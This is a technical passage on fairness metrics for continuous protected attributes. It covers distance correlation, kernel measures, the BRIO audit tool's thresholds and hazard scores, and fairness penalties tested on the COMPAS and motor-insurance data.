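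- The average difference is 17.78 years in age and 0.133 in score. Their product is 2.370.
- The last term compares one person's age with a second person's and the same person's score with a third person's. For people aged 20, the average differences are 20 years and 0.1, for those aged 40 they are 13.33 years and 0.2, and for those aged 60 they are again 20 years and 0.1. The products are 2, 2.667 and 2, and their average is 2.222.

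The result is 2.667 + 2.370 − 2 × 2.222 = 0.593, which is above zero, as it should be.

If score and age are independent, all three averages equal the product of the average age difference and the average score difference, so they cancel out. The converse also holds, which a second formula for the same quantity makes clear:

dCov² = (1/π²) ∬ |φ(t, u) − φ_A(t) φ_S(u)|² / (t² u²) dt du.

Here π is the mathematical constant, φ is the characteristic function of age and score together, and φ_A and φ_S are those of age and score separately. A characteristic function encodes a probability distribution without losing information. Age and score are independent exactly when φ equals the product of φ_A and φ_S. Edelmann, Terzer and Richards (2022), in *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance*, give a short proof that the integral is positive whenever age and score are dependent. Characteristic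 functions are continuous, so if φ differs from the product at one point, it also differs in a region around that point. The integrand is never negative, so nothing can cancel that region's contribution.

Distance covariance depends on units, so measuring age in months instead of years would multiply dCov² by 12. Distance correlation removes the units. Its square is dCov² divided by the square root of the product dCov²(age, age) × dCov²(score, score). In the example it is 0.56. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) shows that it reaches its maximum of 1 only if the score is a straight-line function of age.

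To estimate distance covariance from a sample, the auditor averages over pairs of people, then checks the result with a permutation test. Edelmann and colleagues tried this on three artificial datasets of 600 points with non-linear patterns. Distance covariance gave a p-value of 0.00001 each time, while ordinary covariance gave 0.66, 0.13 and 0.89.

Distance covariance can also handle several attributes at once. Lee and colleagues combine age, sex and ethnicity into one vector and penalize the distance covariance between that vector and the predictions during training. The computing time grows with the square of the number of people, rather than with the cube as in an earlier kernel method.

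### Maximal correlation and kernel methods

Maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of age and any function of the score. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to Hirschfeld (1935), Gebelein (1941) and Rényi (1959). Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui proposed it as a fairness measure in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (2019). Like distance correlation, maximal correlation is zero only if age and score are independent. In the three-age example it is 1, because age determines the score.

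Because the maximal correlation allows any function, it can be 1 in a sample even when the scores are random. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* that this happens when everyone has a different age, since some function of age then matches every score perfectly. Age groups of one person each have the same problem. Software therefore has to restrict the functions it considers. Mary and colleagues do so by smoothing the data, while Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use neural networks. The result then depends on the amount of smoothing or the design of the network.

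Giuliani and colleagues instead let the user specify which functions of age the measure includes, such as polynomials up to a certain degree. This is more transparent, but the choice can hide a disparity. If the user allows only straight lines, the measure is the slope of the score against age, which is zero in the three-age example.

Kernel methods replace age groups with weighted averages. To estimate the average score at 40, they give people close to 40 more weight than people further away. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, use such estimates to calculate

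∫ |m(a) − m̄| p(a) da,

where m(a) is the average score at age a, m̄ is the overall average and p(a) is the density of age a. The measure is the average gap between people's age-specific mean and the overall mean. In the example it is 0.133, or 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports that the error of this smoothed estimate shrinks faster with sample size than the error with separate groups.

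Petrulionyte and colleagues square the gaps instead, which gives the variance of the average prediction across ages. For yes/no predictions, this variance is the limit of Shilova and colleagues' objective as the groups become narrower. Petrulionyte and colleagues estimate the averages with a neural network because the kernel method's grid becomes too large with many attributes. The grid would need 3.57 trillion points for ten attributes, but its size is not a problem for age alone.

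Both measures compare only averages, so they can be zero even when the score distributions differ. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) smooths whole distributions instead. The multi-group JSD has a version without age groups, the mutual information between score and exact age, but estimating it also requires smoothing or narrow bins.

### What an auditor gains and loses without age cuts

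The measures give very different numbers for the three-age example:

| Measure | Value | What the auditor has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 0 | Nothing |
| Distance correlation | 0.56 | How to measure differences in age |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | Amount of smoothing or network design |
| Average gap from the overall mean | 0.133 | Amount of smoothing |
| Multi-group JSD with a group for each age | 0.918 bits | Age bins and score bins |

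If age isn't cut into groups, nobody can choose the cuts to hide a disparity, but the other settings can still be manipulated somewhat. Heavy smoothing makes young and old look alike, much as broad age bins do. Distance correlation needs the fewest choices, but it treats the step from 20 to 30 as equal to the step from 60 to 70, and using the logarithm of age would change the result. The scale of age matters even more if age and sex are combined in one vector, because a difference of 20 years outweighs the difference of 1 between the codes for men and women.

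The results are also harder to explain. Total variation distance connects the JSD to selection rates, but a distance correlation of 0.56 has no equally simple interpretation. *FairSplit* (2026) proves that a related kernel measure limits the gap between groups' average predictions, but only for categorical attributes, and the limit is loose when one group is small. Shilova and colleagues object that measures of overall dependence do not identify who is disadvantaged, which an organisation needs to know if the law forbids it to disadvantage specific groups.

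For most audits, it seems best to test for disparity using exact ages and describe it using age groups. A permutation test of distance covariance can detect a U-shaped pattern that a single cut would miss. The auditor can then report the JSD for age groups fixed in advance, next to a smoothed curve of the average score at each age. The curve shows whether the groups combine people whom the model scores very differently.

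## How audit tools turn divergences into a verdict

To judge whether a JSD of 0.03 bits is acceptable, someone must decide how much disparity to allow. Some audit tools leave that decision to the user. BRIO, the tool used in two of the German Credit audits in earlier sections, can make it automatically by comparing each divergence with a threshold. It then combines the results for several protected attributes into one risk value.

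BRIO came out of a research project on bias, risk and opacity in AI, led from the University of Milan. The company Alkemy helped turn it into open-source software. The University of Milan's *MIRAI (Milano Responsible AI) takes off!* announces a spin-off that offers the project's methods to businesses.

### From a score to a flag

A BRIO audit starts from a table with one row per person, containing the model's output and the person's characteristics. The user picks the output to examine and a "sensitive feature", BRIO's name for a protected attribute. In their 2024 study of German Credit, Coraglia and colleagues examined the labels they got by cutting the credit score at 550, rather than the score itself, so each JSD in their audit compares two selection rates.

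BRIO then calculates the JSD or the total variation distance for every pair of groups and takes the maximum, minimum or average. It also gives the standard deviation of the pairwise values, which helps to show whether an average comes from a few large disparities or many small ones. It then compares the result with the threshold. According to Alkemy's package documentation, the output is "True" if the distance is below the threshold. "False" therefore means possible bias, although a user could easily read it as "no bias".

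The verdict can depend on whether a tool uses the maximum or the average of the pairwise divergences. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of applicants in three age groups and 45% in a fourth. The three pairs that include the fourth group each have a JSD of 0.017 bits, and the other three pairs have zero. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, a tool that uses the maximum reports a violation, but one that uses the average, 0.009 bits, does not.

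### How much disparity the threshold allows

BRIO users can set their own threshold. If they don't, BRIO calculates one between 0.005 and 0.05 (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023, *BRIOxAlkemy*). If the user chooses high sensitivity, the threshold is in the lower half of that range (0.005 to 0.0275), and if they choose low sensitivity, it is in the upper half (0.0275 to 0.05). Within each half, the threshold falls as the number of groups or people rises.

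The published papers do not explain why the range runs from 0.005 to 0.05. The bound that links the JSD to total variation gives these numbers a practical meaning:

| Threshold | Largest gap in selection rates that can pass, using the JSD in bits | Largest gap that can pass, using total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.0275 | 19.5 points | 2.75 points |
| 0.05 | 26.3 points | 5 points |

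Under the most lenient thresholds, a lender could approve 37% of one group and 63% of another and still pass, because the JSD is 0.049 bits. The COMPAS labels from ProPublica's tables would also pass, with a gap of 24 percentage points and a JSD of 0.042 bits.

BRIO uses the same range of automatic thresholds for total variation and the JSD, so switching to the JSD makes the test much more lenient. Approval rates of 50% and 60% have a total variation distance of 0.1, which is a violation at any automatic threshold. Their JSD is 0.0073 bits, which is a violation only near the strict end of the range. In the 2023 paper, Coraglia and colleagues suggest using the JSD for preliminary analyses because it is less sensitive. A less sensitive measure seems poorly suited to a preliminary check, which should avoid missing real problems.

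They tighten the threshold in larger samples because the results are more precise. In a sample of 40 people, one person's outcome could push the distance over a threshold of 0.01. Allowing for chance is reasonable, but the adjustment also changes how much real disparity is acceptable. With high sensitivity, approval rates of 42.5% and 57.5% (0.016 bits) could pass at a small lender and fail at a large one, although customers would face the same gap at both. A fixed limit on the disparity combined with a confidence interval would allow for chance without changing how much disparity is acceptable.

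The threshold also gets stricter as the number of groups grows, because bias spread over many groups can leave only small differences between any two of them. An auditor who sorts ages into a few broad bins gets a more lenient threshold and often a lower divergence too.

The printed formula is

ε = n_C n_D m + (1 − n_C n_D) M,

where ε is the threshold, n_C is the number of groups, n_D is the number of people, and m and M are the lower and upper limits of the chosen half. It gives a value between m and M only if n_C n_D is between 0 and 1. With two groups, 1,000 people and high sensitivity, the raw counts would give 2,000 × 0.005 − 1,999 × 0.0275, or about −45. The software must therefore rescale the counts first, but neither paper explains how, so a reader cannot reproduce a threshold from the formula.

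The 2023 and 2024 papers also define n_D differently. In the 2023 paper, it is the number of people in the two groups being compared, but in the 2024 paper it appears to cover all the groups. Under the 2023 definition, splitting two equal groups into four equal ones doubles n_C and halves n_D, so their product stays the same and the threshold doesn't tighten.

### Which version of the JSD the threshold applies to

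Both papers define the JSD with base-2 logarithms and without a square root, and the table above assumes that the software does the same. The range would allow gaps of up to 10 to 32 points if the software used natural logarithms, but only 0.6 to 5.9 points if it kept base 2 but returned the square root. The second mistake would be easy to make in Python, which BRIO is written in, because SciPy's ready-made function returns the square root.

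The published experiments make it very unlikely that the reported value is the square root of the JSD. In the 2023 paper, JSD values were an order of magnitude smaller than total variation distances for the same models, whereas the square root of the JSD in bits is never less than 85% of the total variation distance. The experiments don't show which base the logarithm uses, because values in nats are only 31% lower than those in bits. A user can check the base by entering two groups with the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which should give 0.043 in bits or 0.030 in nats.

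### Checks within subclasses

When BRIO finds a violation, the user can repeat the comparison among people who share other characteristics to see whether a legitimate difference between the groups explains the disparity.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants who have savings and 40% of those who don't, regardless of sex. If 75% of men and 25% of women have savings, the lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women. The JSD is 0.030 bits, above every high-sensitivity threshold. Within each savings subclass, however, men and women have the same approval rate, so the JSD is zero and BRIO would report no violation.

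The calculation does not determine whether savings morally justify the gap. Buda and colleagues describe the characteristics for these checks as morally acceptable to use in decisions, and the user has to choose them. If women have fewer savings because employers underpaid them, people would disagree about whether to accept savings as an explanation.

For German Credit, Coraglia and colleagues chose six characteristics: checking account status, credit history, savings, guarantors, property and other instalment plans. Each has three to five possible values. Combining all six gives 3,600 subclasses for 1,000 people, so at least 2,600 must be empty.

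By default, BRIO skips subclasses with fewer than 30 people, but the results can still be noisy. By the small-sample formula, two groups of 30 people with the same true selection rate have an average JSD of about 0.012 bits, and roughly 13% of such pairs have a JSD above 0.0275. The documentation suggests that the minimum applies to the whole subclass, which might contain only 15 men and 15 women. In that case the average is 0.024 bits, and about 28% of pairs are above 0.0275.

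Small subclasses can also hide disparities. The threshold is more lenient when there are fewer people, so a gap that counts as a violation in the whole dataset might pass in every subclass even though nothing explains it. Subclasses below the minimum size are not checked. An auditor should therefore report the number of violations, the number of people the subclass checks covered, and the selection rates in each subclass.

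### Three models of credit card default

In 2023, Coraglia and colleagues tested BRIO on payment data from a Taiwanese card issuer. They trained three models to predict default: a "strong" random forest of 200 decision trees, a "weak" forest of 10 trees, and a "lame" single tree with at most two levels of questions.

The first test compared men with women, using total variation and low sensitivity. All three models passed, with distances of 0.0138, 0.0158 and 0.0278. For yes/no predictions, total variation equals the gap in selection rates, so the largest gap is 2.8 percentage points. The model with a distance of 0.0278 would have failed at high sensitivity, where the threshold can't exceed 0.0275.

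It is unclear which model had the largest distance. The paper gives 0.0278 for the single tree and calls it considerably smaller than the strong model's 0.0138 and the weak model's 0.0158, although it is the largest of the three. The discussion concludes that the strong model had the largest distance and that more powerful models are more likely to produce skewed predictions. That conclusion fits the numbers only if the values for the single tree and the strong model were swapped. If the printed values are correct, the single tree, which is the simplest model, had the largest distance.

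The pattern was the same with the JSD, but the values were much smaller. For example, selection rates of 10% and 12.8% have a JSD of about 0.0014 bits, which would pass even the strictest automatic threshold. A gap that fails with total variation at high sensitivity can therefore pass easily with the JSD.

For education, total variation signalled a violation in all three models, and the distances were almost equal. Coraglia and colleagues question whether education should count as a sensitive feature in this setting. They also tried repayment status, the strongest predictor of default, and got far larger JSDs, as expected from any useful model.

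In their last two experiments, Coraglia and colleagues compared men and women with the same repayment status. The distances varied widely between subclasses, especially for the strong model, so some disparities had cancelled out in the overall comparison. For the single tree, the distance was zero in every subclass. They attribute this to the tree's inability to use repayment status, but it seems more likely that the tree used nothing else. Everyone in a subclass would then get the same prediction, and the distance would have to be zero. Any model that relies on only one characteristic will pass a check within the categories of that characteristic, however large its overall disparity.

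### From violations to hazard and risk

Each test in BRIO can produce many results, one for the whole dataset and one for each subclass. The 2024 paper combines them into a single "hazard" for each protected attribute:

R = Σ δ × q × ∛ε × ∛e × w.

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the test.

- δ is 1 if the comparison is a violation and 0 if it isn't.
- q is the share of all people whom the comparison covers.
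- ε is the threshold.
- e is the amount by which the divergence exceeds the threshold.
- w is a weight that depends on whether the user cares more about group or individual fairness.

The group setting gives more weight to violations in broad classes, such as one between all men and all women, while the individual setting gives more weight to violations between people who share many characteristics. The paper gives no numerical values for w.

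The cube roots are there because ε and e are usually two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the other factors. They also make the hazard very sensitive to small violations and insensitive to large ones. When e grows eightfold, the hazard only doubles.

Because the threshold ε is a factor in the hazard, a user who makes the test stricter can lower the hazard of a large disparity, although the stricter threshold may also add new violations elsewhere. Coraglia and colleagues want a violation of a lenient threshold to count as more serious than a violation of a strict one. But for a given divergence D, e equals D − ε, so the product ε(D − ε) is largest when the threshold is half of D. If the divergence is 0.1 bits, the cube roots of ε and e multiply to 0.136 at a threshold of 0.05 and only 0.078 at 0.005.

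The overall risk is the average hazard across all tests. It has no natural unit, and Coraglia and colleagues say it is fully meaningful only in comparison with similar analyses.

### Results for German Credit

BRIO was run once on the scorecard's labels and once on the actual loan outcomes in the data used to build it, to test whether the model was more unequal than the outcomes. Both runs used the JSD and high sensitivity.

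| Attribute | Hazard in the loan outcomes | Hazard in the model's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

Coraglia and colleagues conclude from the small difference in overall risk that the model is generally fair and adds no significant bias. They also point out that the results got worse for age and better for nationality. The overall figure is nearly unchanged because these changes cancel out, but that doesn't help the age group that the model treats worse. "Nationality" here only separates foreign from domestic workers, and the gender results depend on the faulty codes in the file.

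The printed risk values also differ from the averages of the three hazards, which are about 8% higher, at 0.00612 for the outcomes and 0.00631 for the model. Coraglia and colleagues describe the hazards as examples of partial results, so the risk calculation may have included other tests.

The results also depend on the cut-off of 550. When Coraglia and colleagues tried other cut-offs, neither the lender's estimated profit nor the difference in risk between model and data rose or fell steadily. They judged a cut-off of around 620 to be a good compromise between the two.

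A later study on the same dataset produced risk values on a different scale. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2025) compared three conventional models with eight scorers based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each GPT-4o scorer was given 50 or 250 past loans in its prompt and then rated a new applicant as low or high risk. BRIO gave the paper's logistic regression a risk of 0.131, 22 times the 0.00584 it gave the 2024 scorecard. The paper doesn't report the divergence, threshold or subclasses behind these values, so readers can't tell whether the newer model is less fair or the settings were different.

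In the study, the GPT-4o scorers had risk values of 0.064 to 0.131, and the conventional models 0.131 to 0.142. Lavecchia and colleagues see this as a sign that generative AI reduces bias. However, the scorer with the lowest risk value was right only 53% of the time, while rating every applicant as a low credit risk would have been right about 70% of the time. Its error rates also differed more between age groups than those of the logistic regression (an equalized-odds difference of 0.308 against 0.231). Ratings that have little to do with creditworthiness can get a low risk value because they also have little to do with age or gender. Lavecchia and colleagues also credit prompts in table form with slightly better fairness, but in their results, prompts in ordinary prose had the lower risk value in three of the four comparisons.

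### Bias amplification chains

Buda and colleagues used BRIO to examine where in a model's development a disparity grows. They call the steps a bias amplification chain and describe three links. The training data may misrepresent the population, the people the model is applied to may differ from those in the training data, and the model's predictions may be more unequal than the true outcomes.

For the first link, BRIO compared German Credit with the German population of 2024, using the KL divergence with the population as the reference. It flagged violations for gender (0.1005), age (0.3812) and marital status (0.0300). People aged 25 to 39 make up 54% of the borrowers but 19% of the population, while people over 60 make up 5% of the borrowers and 30% of the population. The loans are about 50 years older than the population figures, and those figures also appear to include children, who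 can't take out loans.

They discussed the second link but did not measure it. For the third, they compared hazards in the true outcomes and in a scorecard's predictions, averaging the JSD over pairs of age groups. The cumulative hazard adds the results for subclasses to the result for the whole dataset.

| | True outcomes | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Age, whole dataset | 0.0202 | 0.0613 |
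| Age, cumulative | 0.0512 | 0.1480 |
| Gender, whole dataset | 0 | 0.0695 |
| Gender, cumulative | 0 | 0.1673 |

The cumulative hazard for age rose by 189%. The percentage change for gender is undefined because the starting value is zero. That zero means every difference between men and women was below the threshold, not that their default rates were the same.

A 189% rise in the hazard can reflect a much larger or smaller rise in the disparity. For the whole dataset, the age hazard tripled. Both tests had the same number of people and groups, so the threshold should have been the same, and because of the cube root, the excess over it must have grown about 28-fold. How much the JSD grew is unclear because the paper gives neither the threshold nor the divergences. If the weight w was 1 and the threshold was 0.005, the average JSD rose from 0.007 to 0.051 bits, almost eightfold. With the same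 weight and a threshold of 0.0275, it rose from 0.028 to 0.036 bits, or by 29%.

### Why the two studies do not show the effect of age bins

The age hazard rose by 53% in one German Credit study and by 189% in the other. The two studies cut age at different points, but this may not explain the whole gap because they also differ in other ways. Coraglia and colleagues checked subclasses based on six characteristics, whereas Buda and colleagues used only two, credit history and guarantors. Both built scorecards with the same software library, though not necessarily the same model, and only the first study reports its cut-off.

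The results for gender show how much these other choices matter. Both studies tested the true outcomes for men and women using the JSD at high sensitivity, but one found a hazard of 0.00165 and the other found zero. The age bins can't explain that difference, and whatever caused it probably affected the age results too.

To isolate the effect of the bins, an auditor would have to apply both sets of cuts to the same predictions and keep every other setting the same. Comparing the pairwise JSDs directly would be best, because BRIO's threshold and hazard can both change with the number and size of the groups.

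### SageMaker Clarify and FairLens

Other tools calculate a distance but leave the verdict to the user. SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon Web Services, includes the JSD among its measures of bias. Like BRIO's German Credit audits, it compares the distribution of labels, such as approved and refused, between two groups. It gives the result in nats and sets no limit. Its only guidance is that values near zero mean similar distributions. An auditor who wanted to apply BRIO's range would first have to convert it to nats, which gives 0.0035 to 0.035.

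Clarify also offers total variation, which AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* describes as the number of outcomes in one group that would have to change to match the other. This is easier to explain than the JSD in an audit of yes/no decisions. Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

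The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI describes *FairLens*, an open-source Python library that works with scores as well as labels. FairLens compares each group with the whole dataset instead of with the other groups. It lists a distance and a p-value for each group, and can average the distances, giving larger groups more weight. The multi-group JSD is the same kind of average, with the KL divergence as the distance.

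Comparing a group with the whole dataset makes large groups look less unusual than small ones. In the COMPAS tutorial from FairLens, men have a distance of 0.016 from the overall distribution and women 0.069. Men are closer because they make up 81% of the defendants, so the overall distribution is mostly their own. Both figures come from the same difference between men and women, about 0.085.

The tutorial also compares black and white defendants directly, using three distances other than the JSD. One of them, the Hellinger distance, is 0.215. When two distributions are fairly close, the square of their Hellinger distance is roughly their JSD in nats, so the JSD between the two groups' COMPAS scores is about 0.06 to 0.07 bits. That is above every automatic threshold in BRIO, whereas the 0.042 bits for the high-risk and low-risk labels could pass. The verdict on COMPAS could therefore depend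 on whether the auditor converts the scores to these labels before comparing the groups.

The p-values in FairLens also need checking. For the same COMPAS scores, the tutorial lists p = 0.54 for the 3,175 black defendants, which would indicate no significant difference between their scores and everyone else's. The OECD entry's sample report on COMPAS, which uses the raw scores of 9,023 black defendants, lists a similar distance but a p-value of about 10⁻¹³³. The difference in sample size cannot explain this gap, and the histograms of the 3,175 defendants' scores make 0.54 implausible. A permutation test would show whether that p-value is wrong.

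## Using the divergence to tune a model

An auditor usually calculates the JSD for a finished model. Lee and colleagues also use it during development to decide how much accuracy to give up for more similar score distributions. They train several models, each with a different strength of penalty for disparity, and use the multi-group JSD to choose between them.

### The training objective

Training normally looks for the version of a model with the lowest prediction error. Lee and colleagues add a second term and minimise

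prediction error + λ × dependence between predictions and protected attributes,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. At a strength of zero, only accuracy counts. At very high strengths, training makes the subgroups' predictions almost identical, at a growing cost in accuracy. The penalty uses distance covariance, which works with exact ages. The developer needs the protected attributes to calculate it, but the model does not need them as inputs. This matters to insurers in the EU, where the law forbids gender as an input to prices.

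The paper compares two penalties meant to detect disparities between combined subgroups, such as young black men. The vector penalty (CCdCov) joins sex, ethnicity and age into one vector and measures its distance covariance with the predictions. The joint penalty (JdCov) adds up the dependence within every combination of the variables, including combinations of protected attributes alone.

The JSD itself is not part of the objective. Developers can also penalise a divergence directly, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* does with a related measure, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. Calculating this measure involves comparing every pair of people, so the paper uses small batches of the training data instead of the whole set.

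### Why they use the JSD to choose the strength

Lee and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first is the variance of the subgroups' average predictions, divided by the variance of all predictions. It is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.2 means that differences between subgroup averages account for 20% of the variation in scores. But it can be zero even when the distributions differ, so they report it without using it to choose λ.

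The second is a significance test. A developer could pick the weakest penalty at which the test no longer rejects independence. But because p-values depend on sample size, a developer with more data would end up with a stronger penalty and a less accurate model. Another flaw is that the test that goes with the joint penalty checks whether all the variables are independent of one another, so an association between age and ethnicity can make it significant even if the model's predictions depend on neither.

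They also use the JSD to check the penalty. When the penalty is very strong, the penalty term can look small after training even though the subgroups' distributions have moved apart, and the JSD can reveal this.

Lee and colleagues first set aside 20% of the data for a final test. They choose the design of the neural network without any penalty, then train it at each penalty strength on 70% of the remaining data and measure the JSD and the prediction error on the other 30%. They suggest looking for the "elbow" of the resulting curve, the point after which a stronger penalty hardly lowers the JSD. The developer still makes the final choice, and Lee and colleagues call their own choice for COMPAS arbitrary.

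### Results for COMPAS

The COMPAS model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The protected attributes are sex, ethnicity and age. Training uses exact ages, but the JSD compares 24 subgroups with age divided into thirds. Lee and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 80 in steps of 5 and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

The ranked probability score measures prediction error, so lower scores are better. For a yes/no outcome, it is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For example, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the person reoffends and 0.09 if not. "Share" in the table is the fraction of the variance in predictions that comes from differences between subgroup averages.

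| Strength | Vector penalty: error | JSD | Share | Joint penalty: error | JSD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 0.344 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.2199 | 0.029 | 0.132 |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.2223 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.024 | 0.120 | 0.2242 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 0.088 | 0.2265 | 0.020 | 0.071 |

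At strength 10, the JSD is 74% lower with the vector penalty and 85% lower with the joint penalty. The increase in error is small, but the model was not much better than a constant prediction to begin with. About 45% of defendants in the data reoffended, so predicting 0.45 for everyone would give an error of about 0.2475. At strength 10, the model loses about 5% of its advantage over this baseline with the vector penalty and 15% with the joint penalty. At strength 80, it loses about 27% and 35%, respectively.

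The paper does not give the unit of the JSD. If it is nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average gap between a subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate, weighted by subgroup size, to √(JSD/2). This limit falls from 31 percentage points without a penalty to 16 or 12 points at strength 10. The penalty has less effect on subgroup averages, whose share of the variance falls by only 35% with the vector penalty.

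The two penalties are on different scales, so comparing them at the same λ is not very informative. Lee and colleagues instead compare models with the same JSD. A strength of 10 with the joint penalty gives nearly the same JSD as 25 with the vector penalty, and the joint penalty has the lower error. For developers who will accept only a very small loss of accuracy, however, the vector penalty gives a much lower JSD. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) chose between settings of its own method by plotting accuracy against fairness for each setting and picking the one with the largest area under the curve, which avoids judging a method at a single strength.

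Lee and colleagues chose these two strengths, 10 and 25, and retrained the models for the final test. Both penalties reduced the JSD from 0.188 to about 0.03. The share of correct predictions fell from 66.3% to 63.2% with the vector penalty and to 64.6% with the joint penalty. Measured by the ranked probability score, the model lost about a third of its advantage over a constant prediction with the vector penalty and just over a quarter with the joint penalty, roughly twice the loss in the validation data. Significance tests still firmly rejected independence, which Lee and colleagues expected because they had aimed to reduce the disparity rather than remove it.

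### How did they bin the predictions?

Lee and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they turned continuous predictions into distributions. They describe the age bins but not the score bins, and they don't mention smoothing in connection with the JSD.

The lowest JSD for COMPAS, 0.019, is too low to have come from ten equal-count score bins. The validation set has about 1,500 people in 24 subgroups, and by the small-sample formula, such bins would give an average JSD of about 0.07 nats even if all the subgroups had the same true distribution. The predictions must therefore have been smoothed, or the bins must have been so wide that most people fell into two or three of them.

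AGI Lab's *Beyond pairwise correlation*, a tutorial with code for the insurance model described below, loads a function for estimating smoothed densities. This suggests that the JSD was computed from smoothed densities, but the tutorial also draws density curves and may use the function only for those. Without the bandwidth or the bin edges, nobody can compare the value of 0.029 with a JSD from another audit. Comparing JSDs at different strengths is safer, provided the method stayed the same.

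### Why the JSD stops falling

With the joint penalty, the JSD reaches its lowest value, 0.0191, at strength 40 and then rises slightly to 0.0196 at strength 80. The share of variance between subgroup averages keeps falling, from 0.077 to 0.071. This can happen when the averages move closer together but the shapes of the distributions become less similar.

Lee and colleagues blame the training problems on the very strong association between age and ethnicity in the COMPAS data. The joint penalty includes terms for combinations of attributes, and they argue that no change in the predictions can remove some of these terms. The terms disturb training more as the penalty's strength rises.

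This explanation seems incomplete. The terms that involve only protected attributes are constant, so they don't affect training. The other terms are all zero if the predictions are independent of the attributes taken together, as they would be if everyone got the same score. In theory, then, the joint penalty also pushes the model towards parity.

Another possible cause is that the formula in the paper's appendix reverses the sign of a quantity that the penalty multiplies across variables. The minus signs cancel in terms with two variables, but terms with three variables become negative. A model that gave high scores to young men and older women, and low scores to everyone else, could then reduce its penalty. If the code follows the printed formula, a strong joint penalty would reward some of the disparities it is supposed to prevent. The rise of 0.0005 may also be noise, since the paper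 gives averages over the ten seeds but not how much the results varied.

### Results for motor insurance

The second application predicts how many claims for damage to other people's property a driver will make. The data cover 100,000 policies from 2009 and 2010. The protected attributes are gender and region of residence, which can stand in for ethnicity or wealth. Combining gender with the ten regions gives 20 subgroups. The model uses neither attribute as an input, so any disparity comes through other variables. Age is an input here but not a protected attribute.

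| Strength | Vector penalty: error | JSD | Joint penalty: error | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1192 | 0.0289 | 0.1192 | 0.0289 |
| 10 | 0.1197 | 0.0079 | 0.1199 | 0.0061 |
| 40 | 0.1208 | 0.0016 | 0.1212 | 0.0012 |
| 150 | 0.1221 | 0.0006 | 0.1229 | 0.0005 |

The JSD starts much lower than in COMPAS and does not rise again at high strengths. Lee and colleagues expected this because gender and region are almost unrelated in these data. Here the vector penalty is more accurate at the same JSD. This is the reverse of the result at their chosen strengths for COMPAS.

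For the final test they set the vector penalty's strength to 40 and the joint penalty's to 30. The JSD fell from 0.0282 to 0.0018 with the vector penalty and 0.0015 with the joint penalty. If these values are in nats, the limit on the average gap from the overall selection rate fell from 12 percentage points to about 3. Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for counts, rose by 0.8% and 1.6% respectively. An insurer would also have to check the overall price level, because a penalised model may predict too many or too few claims in total. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the predictions afterwards so that the totals match.

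The paper states that the fairness measures are slightly lower in the training data than in the test data. This is true of every measure except the JSD, which is 60% to 110% higher in the training data. One possible reason is that the smoothing bandwidth may narrow as the sample grows. The training set is four times as large as the test set, and narrower smoothing preserves more of the differences between the groups' score distributions.

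### When the measure becomes the target

A model that gives everyone the same score has a JSD of zero but is useless. Lee and colleagues warn about this, so they track prediction error alongside the JSD. This example does not address the separate question of whether equal distributions are the right aim.

A model can also lower its JSD by moving its scores only part of the way towards a constant. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.25 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.45. With score bins 0.1 wide, the JSD is 1 bit. If training pulls the scores towards the average, to 0.34 and 0.36, both groups fall in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 and the JSD is zero. The squared distance covariance falls by 90%. Yet a threshold of 0.35 still selects everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

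Equal-count bins would prevent this, because they depend on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. A fixed smoothing bandwidth has the same weakness as fixed bins. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* sets its bandwidth from the median distance between data points. That bandwidth would shrink along with the scores if the developer recalculated it during training.

Binning ages can also hide disparities, because the JSD between bins can be zero even when scores differ by age within a bin. In COMPAS, the oldest third covers everyone from 38 to 96. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by using exact ages in the penalty, but they choose the penalty's strength using a JSD that cannot detect differences within a third.

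Some of these differences remained in the final test, where predictions for the very young and the old still stood out in several subgroups. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people at these ages. The way they scale age may also contribute. They rescale ages from 0 to 1, so if the vector penalty uses the rescaled values, a 20-year difference counts as about 0.26, compared with 1 for a difference in sex and 1.41 for a difference in ethnicity.

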